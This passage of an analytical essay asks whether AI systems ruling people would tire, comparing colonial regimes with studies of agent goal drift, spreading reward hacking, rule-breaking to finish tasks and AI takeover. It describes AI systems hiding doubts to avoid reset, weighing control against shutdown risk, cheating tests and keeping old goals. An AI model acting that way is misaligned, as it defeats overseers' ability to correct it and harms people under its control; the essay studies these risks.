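The figure for success is low because Clare expected the rest of the world to resist. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus responded to a version of the estimate that was about a hundred times lower. He thought the danger was considerably greater than that, although he had in mind a regime that controls only a substantial part of humanity's future. All these numbers are guesses, and they mostly show that the answer depends on whether other powers survive to oppose the ruler.

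### What could still weaken AI rule

At first, AI rulers would need human workers. Computers run on electricity, and making chips takes mines, chemical plants and specialized factories in several countries. AI systems of roughly human ability could design and manage much of this, but they would need people to do the physical work until they had enough robots. Until then, a strike could hurt them, as strikes hurt the rulers of South Africa.

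Bales argues that rulers in this position might prefer trade to force. If an AI system attacked people, they would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled. Paying them for their work could be cheaper and safer. This would give humans some bargaining power, but only while their work was hard to replace. People would also have to recognize the danger and act together during that time, which could be difficult if the AI systems were good employers.

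Rivalry between societies could outlast other sources of change. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky lists several sources that technology might remove, including ageing, generational turnover, natural disasters and governments' limited ability to see what is going on. He is much less sure that technology would end competition between societies, since even a government with complete control at home can be attacked from outside.

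Karnofsky thinks competition might end if one side got a few months ahead in AI and turned that lead into the equivalent of centuries of technological progress. It might also end if the main powers agreed to divide up space, or if settlements there proved easier to defend than to attack. He thinks lock-in is a serious possibility, but he calls his own treatment of it underdeveloped and says he is far from confident in it.

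Competition between AI rulers would not necessarily free anyone. Namibia, for example, passed from German to South African rule before it became independent. Karnofsky thinks lasting military competition could fill the galaxy with digital beings that do little except strive for resources. Kulveit and colleagues see competition as a cause of human disempowerment, because firms and states would hand more and more decisions to AI to avoid losing to rivals that did. Nobody would need to seize power, so there might be no ruler whose resolve could fail.

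A ruler with fixed goals may also adapt badly. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan observes that totalitarian leaders failed to prevent events they themselves regarded as catastrophic. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, partly because his subordinates were afraid to bring bad news, which could look like disloyalty. If an institution reset every AI system that showed doubt, it might create a similar problem, because any system that wanted to avoid a reset would have a reason to hide its doubts.

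The defences in *AGI and Lock-in* can also make an institution adapt poorly. A very cautious institution might ban philosophy or stop all technological progress to protect its original values, and then fail to develop something it needed to survive. But Stalin's blindness was so dangerous because Germany could invade. A ruler without rivals could make large mistakes for a very long time, so the argument about poor adaptation is strongest when there is still competition.

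Lock-in may be more likely over longer periods. Karnofsky points out that a society that rejects it can always accept it later, whereas a few years under a government that wants it could make it last indefinitely. If the chance of lock-in were 5 per cent per century, the chance of avoiding it for fifty centuries would be 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent.

This calculation assumes that no society ever escapes lock-in. If a society has a chance *p* of becoming locked in each century and, once locked in, a chance *e* of escaping, it spends a share *p* ÷ (*p* + *e*) of its time locked in over the long run. That share is 83 per cent when *p* is 5 per cent and *e* is 1 per cent, and half when both are 5 per cent. Imperial rulers' weariness helped make *e* greater than zero, so we cannot use the argument from time to determine whether AI rulers would tire.

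### Metropole or settlers?

AI could also reduce the value of controlling people, not just the cost. Suppose control costs 0.1 per cent of output, but machines do nearly everything better than people, so human labour adds only 0.05 per cent. A ruler interested only in that labour would stop governing people, even though control was cheap. Bales argues that very capable AI systems would gain little from human labour and have little to fear from human anger, so they might not bother to dominate us. He thinks the danger is greatest in a middle range of ability, which may well include roughly human ability.

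Fear could easily outweigh these small sums. Suppose an AI system believes that free humans would have a 1 per cent chance of shutting it down each year. By letting them go, it would lose on average 1 per cent of that year's output, ten times what it spends on control, and much more if it also counts output lost in later years. It would then decide based on what it stood to lose, as many settlers did.

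People who used AI to rule foreigners from a safe country of their own would resemble a metropole, because they could leave and keep everything they had at home. People who had used AI to take over their own country would be more like white South Africans, since they would live among the people they ruled and might expect prison or worse if they gave up power. They could perhaps go into exile, unless they had taken over the whole world.

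It is harder to say whether AI systems would have anywhere to withdraw to. A program can move more easily than any settler, and a copy could survive on a distant server or eventually on another planet. But humans who had regained control would probably search for every copy, because one that survived might try to take power again. If humans regaining control meant shutdown, AI systems would have no safe place to go.

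An AI system might value its own survival only as a means to some goal. It could then accept being shut down if others were likely to carry on the work, but it would still have a lot to lose if humans meant to abandon the goal as well.

The settler majorities of the United States and Australia are the more worrying comparison. AI systems could come to outnumber people, supply their own forces, and want land, energy and materials more than human labour, in which case a strike would not hurt them. Even if they tired of governing people and stopped issuing orders, they could keep the power stations, much as the settlers kept the land after Britain left America.

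South Africa's white rulers gave up power partly because the ANC promised them safety. They could believe the promise partly because whites still ran much of the army, the civil service and the economy, which the new government needed. Humans who promised not to shut down an AI system would have to make breaking that promise similarly harmful to themselves, perhaps by leaving the system some means of protecting itself. But they would also need to be sure the system could not use those means to take back control. An amnesty might be enough for people ruling through AI if they trusted someone else to enforce it.

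## Experiments on whether AI agents keep to their goals

The argument that AI rulers would never tire assumes that an AI system keeps the goal it starts with. Researchers have begun to test this assumption on AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. The tests mostly involve office work and programming rather than government, but they do measure goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from its assigned objective.

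### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt (the instructions a model receives before it starts work) gave the agent a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Each step represented three months of trading. The available shares offered either low emissions or high profits, so the agent had to choose between the two.

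The researchers then pushed the agent towards the other goal without telling it to switch. They showed it news stories reporting that rival funds were doing better, sent it emails in which investors and staff complained about the strategy, and distracted it with technical questions. Once it had begun to drift, they added articles praising its new direction.

Arike and colleagues scored drift by comparing each run with one in which the agent faced no pressure. An agent that put 80 per cent of its budget into low-emission companies without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure scored 0.2. The highest possible score was 1.

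When the prompt was simply to maximize profits, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two most capable models drifted most. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" almost eliminated drift.

In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily, notice for itself when the fund had reached a target, and then go back to cutting emissions. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its instructions almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (usually short words or parts of longer ones), which is about the length of a novel. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. All four models drifted to some degree, mostly by failing to sell shares they already held in polluting companies.

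The agents seem to have drifted because they imitated their own past behaviour, rather than because they wore out over time. When the researchers replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most agents drifted much less. When they filled the record with examples of the agent replying in gibberish, drift increased with the number of examples. However, most of the correlations behind the imitation explanation were not statistically significant.

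### Taking over from a weaker agent

Newer models do much better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran it on models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure.

They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. The original goal was still in the system prompt, but the agent in the record had been ignoring it. Several models that had resisted the pressure continued the drift, and others recognized the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered. In a longer version with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did.

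Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps and then rewrote its system prompt to make emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch and kept pursuing profit.

If a group that ruled through AI lost the will to rule, it would still need its AI systems to follow the new policy. De Gaulle could rely on conscripts to disobey the generals who rejected his new policy in Algeria. A ruler whose AI systems continued an old policy through inertia might have no similar group to rely on.

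### Instructions against trained values

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested whether agents break some instructions more readily than others. They gave three coding agents 12 programming tasks per run, with a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. For example, an agent might be told to skip a security check to make a payment program faster. Comments in the code contained arguments against the instruction, written as if by colleagues or auditors.

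GPT-5 mini at first followed the instruction to skip the check, but by the ninth task it disobeyed the instruction every time. The researchers shuffled the tasks between runs, so the increase cannot be due to harder tasks coming last. When they reversed the conflict, telling the agent to keep the check while the comments argued for speed, it showed no comparable drift. Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy and security in other versions of the test, but hardly at all in this one.

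This is the closest parallel to officials who lose faith in a policy. An agent's training had apparently given it values that its instructions contradicted, and repeated arguments brought those values out. A human ruler who ordered AI systems to do something contrary to their training might therefore face growing disobedience, but could also retrain them. AI systems that ruled for themselves would be pursuing goals they already had, and these experiments suggest that such goals may be more stable than instructions. Neither Saebo and colleagues nor Arike and colleagues directly tested the stability of trained goals.

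### How cheating spreads in a group

A government run by AI would probably consist of many agents reading one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens in such groups when one agent cheats. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, where each working session of a model counted as one agent. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. It was instructed not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to report the problem if it could not finish honestly.

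Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. Agents in teams could also see a shared record of their teammates' code. The table combines results from several of the experiments, most of which used the same OpenAI model.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
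| In a network of 256 agents, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In the same kind of network, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

Team members also cheated without an example to follow. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent did so. Vaid traced this to one sentence telling them that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on their next problem: 70 per cent did, compared with 32 per cent of the others. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the gap shrank to 39 against 32 per cent. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Restarting agents seems to remove much of the habit, which supports the idea that a ruling AI could reset its copies.

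Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. When an unlabelled record contained one cheater and no warnings, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but only 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent still cheated after a warning. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

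The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case among 100 Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones.

Conduct can therefore change quickly across a group of AI agents without any retraining. Discontent also spread among the Portuguese captains of 1973, but they wanted to stop fighting. The agents in Vaid's study were trying to pass a test, and cheating spread among them as a way to do it.

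### From hours to weeks

Agents now work for far longer than the ones in the stock-trading test. In *3D GameDev Arena* (November 2026), agents built computer games in runs that lasted hours and took around a thousand calls to the model. Between 96 and 100 per cent of their work served the assigned goal. On the largest projects, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan less closely in the last quarter of a run, but it was still building the game it had been assigned.

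In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days. Each town had ten agents, which could vote on laws, trade, steal and attack one another, and died if they ran out of energy. Four of the towns used a single model each (Claude, Grok, Gemini or GPT-5 mini), and the fifth used a mixture.

All the agents in the Grok town died within four days, after widespread violence and arson. The Claude agents all survived and committed no crimes, although they lied to one another about being short of credits. An agent's behaviour also depended on which other agents were in its town. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions in the Grok town but in only 0.4 per cent in the mixed town.

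The voting records bear on Mack's theory that a government gives up when its own side divides. Claude agents voted for proposals 98 per cent of the time, while voting in the mixed town was close to deadlock. A government made up of copies of one model might have few internal factions for opponents of a policy to join. But the Gemini town had a healthy amount of disagreement, so using a single model does not guarantee unity. This evidence is only suggestive, because Akkil and colleagues used cheaper models and report figures from one representative run per town.

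Even 15 days is short compared with the thirteen years of Portugal's wars, and drift too rare to notice in a short test could matter over such periods. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of permanently abandoning its goal. A 15-day test of a hundred agents would probably miss this, but about 31 per cent of agents would have drifted after ten years and 97 per cent after a century. If the ruler restored every agent to a tested state each night, only about 1 in 10,000 would drift on any given day. However, an error in the tested state would remain after every reset.

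### Does anything resemble weariness?

*Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, an essay on 3,680 sessions with models from three companies, comes closest to testing for weariness. Half the agents had their work accepted quickly. The others had to revise adequate work five or six times without being told what was wrong.

The overworked agents became slightly more critical of the system they worked in, by about 2 to 5 per cent of the survey scale. When agents wrote notes for their successors, the change in attitude carried over even to successors with easy work. The experiment did not measure whether overworked agents did their jobs less faithfully. The models may have been imitating a badly treated worker, since they learned from human writing.

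AI agents sometimes stop too soon. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to collect a set number of items. The agents completed many of the tasks that required 50 items, but only three of nine attempts per condition when the target was 100. An agent may stop early because it has counted duplicates or wrongly believes it has finished, even if its behavior looks like tiredness.

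Resolve also involves deciding when a goal is no longer worth pursuing. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) adapted a game in which people tend to stick with a goal after a better one becomes available. Two models showed about the same bias as people, while others ranged from one extreme to the other. Some AI systems might therefore share the reluctance to accept past losses that helped keep Soviet troops in Afghanistan, and others might give up much sooner.

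Developers have good commercial reasons to make agents persistent, but persistence can lead agents to break rules. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) set tasks that agents could complete only by violating a documented rule, such as freeing storage space when the only records left to delete were under legal protection. Telling agents to see the task through, and reminding them when they tried to stop, raised the violation rate from 29.2 to 58.3 per cent. Violations fell when the user asked for reasons before each step, but it made little difference when the user only expressed trust.

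### Whom a change of goal would help

Drift would not necessarily benefit the people under AI rule. In the coding experiments, Grok Code Fast 1 was instructed to protect users' privacy but drifted towards exposing their data.

Keeping to a goal can also be harmful. Menon and colleagues ran a second simulation, in which agents decided the order of treatment in an emergency room and were instructed to put insured patients first. Critically ill patients had a 20 per cent chance of dying at each step, and the agents received messages urging them to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models kept putting the insured ahead. The patients were imaginary, and some models may have detected this, but the result gives little reason to expect that evidence of suffering would make an AI system abandon its instructions.

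Agents may also lose the limits on a goal before they lose the goal. When a long task fills an agent's working memory, software usually condenses the record. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) found that one common method preserved only half of the safety constraints in 50 real agent configurations. The game-building agents likewise broke rules about how to work more often than they abandoned the game, and Lee and colleagues' agents broke rules to finish.

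AI rulers that drifted in this way would become less restrained but no more willing to leave. An AI system that forgot a ban on torture but remembered its order to hold the territory would be more dangerous than one that remembered both.
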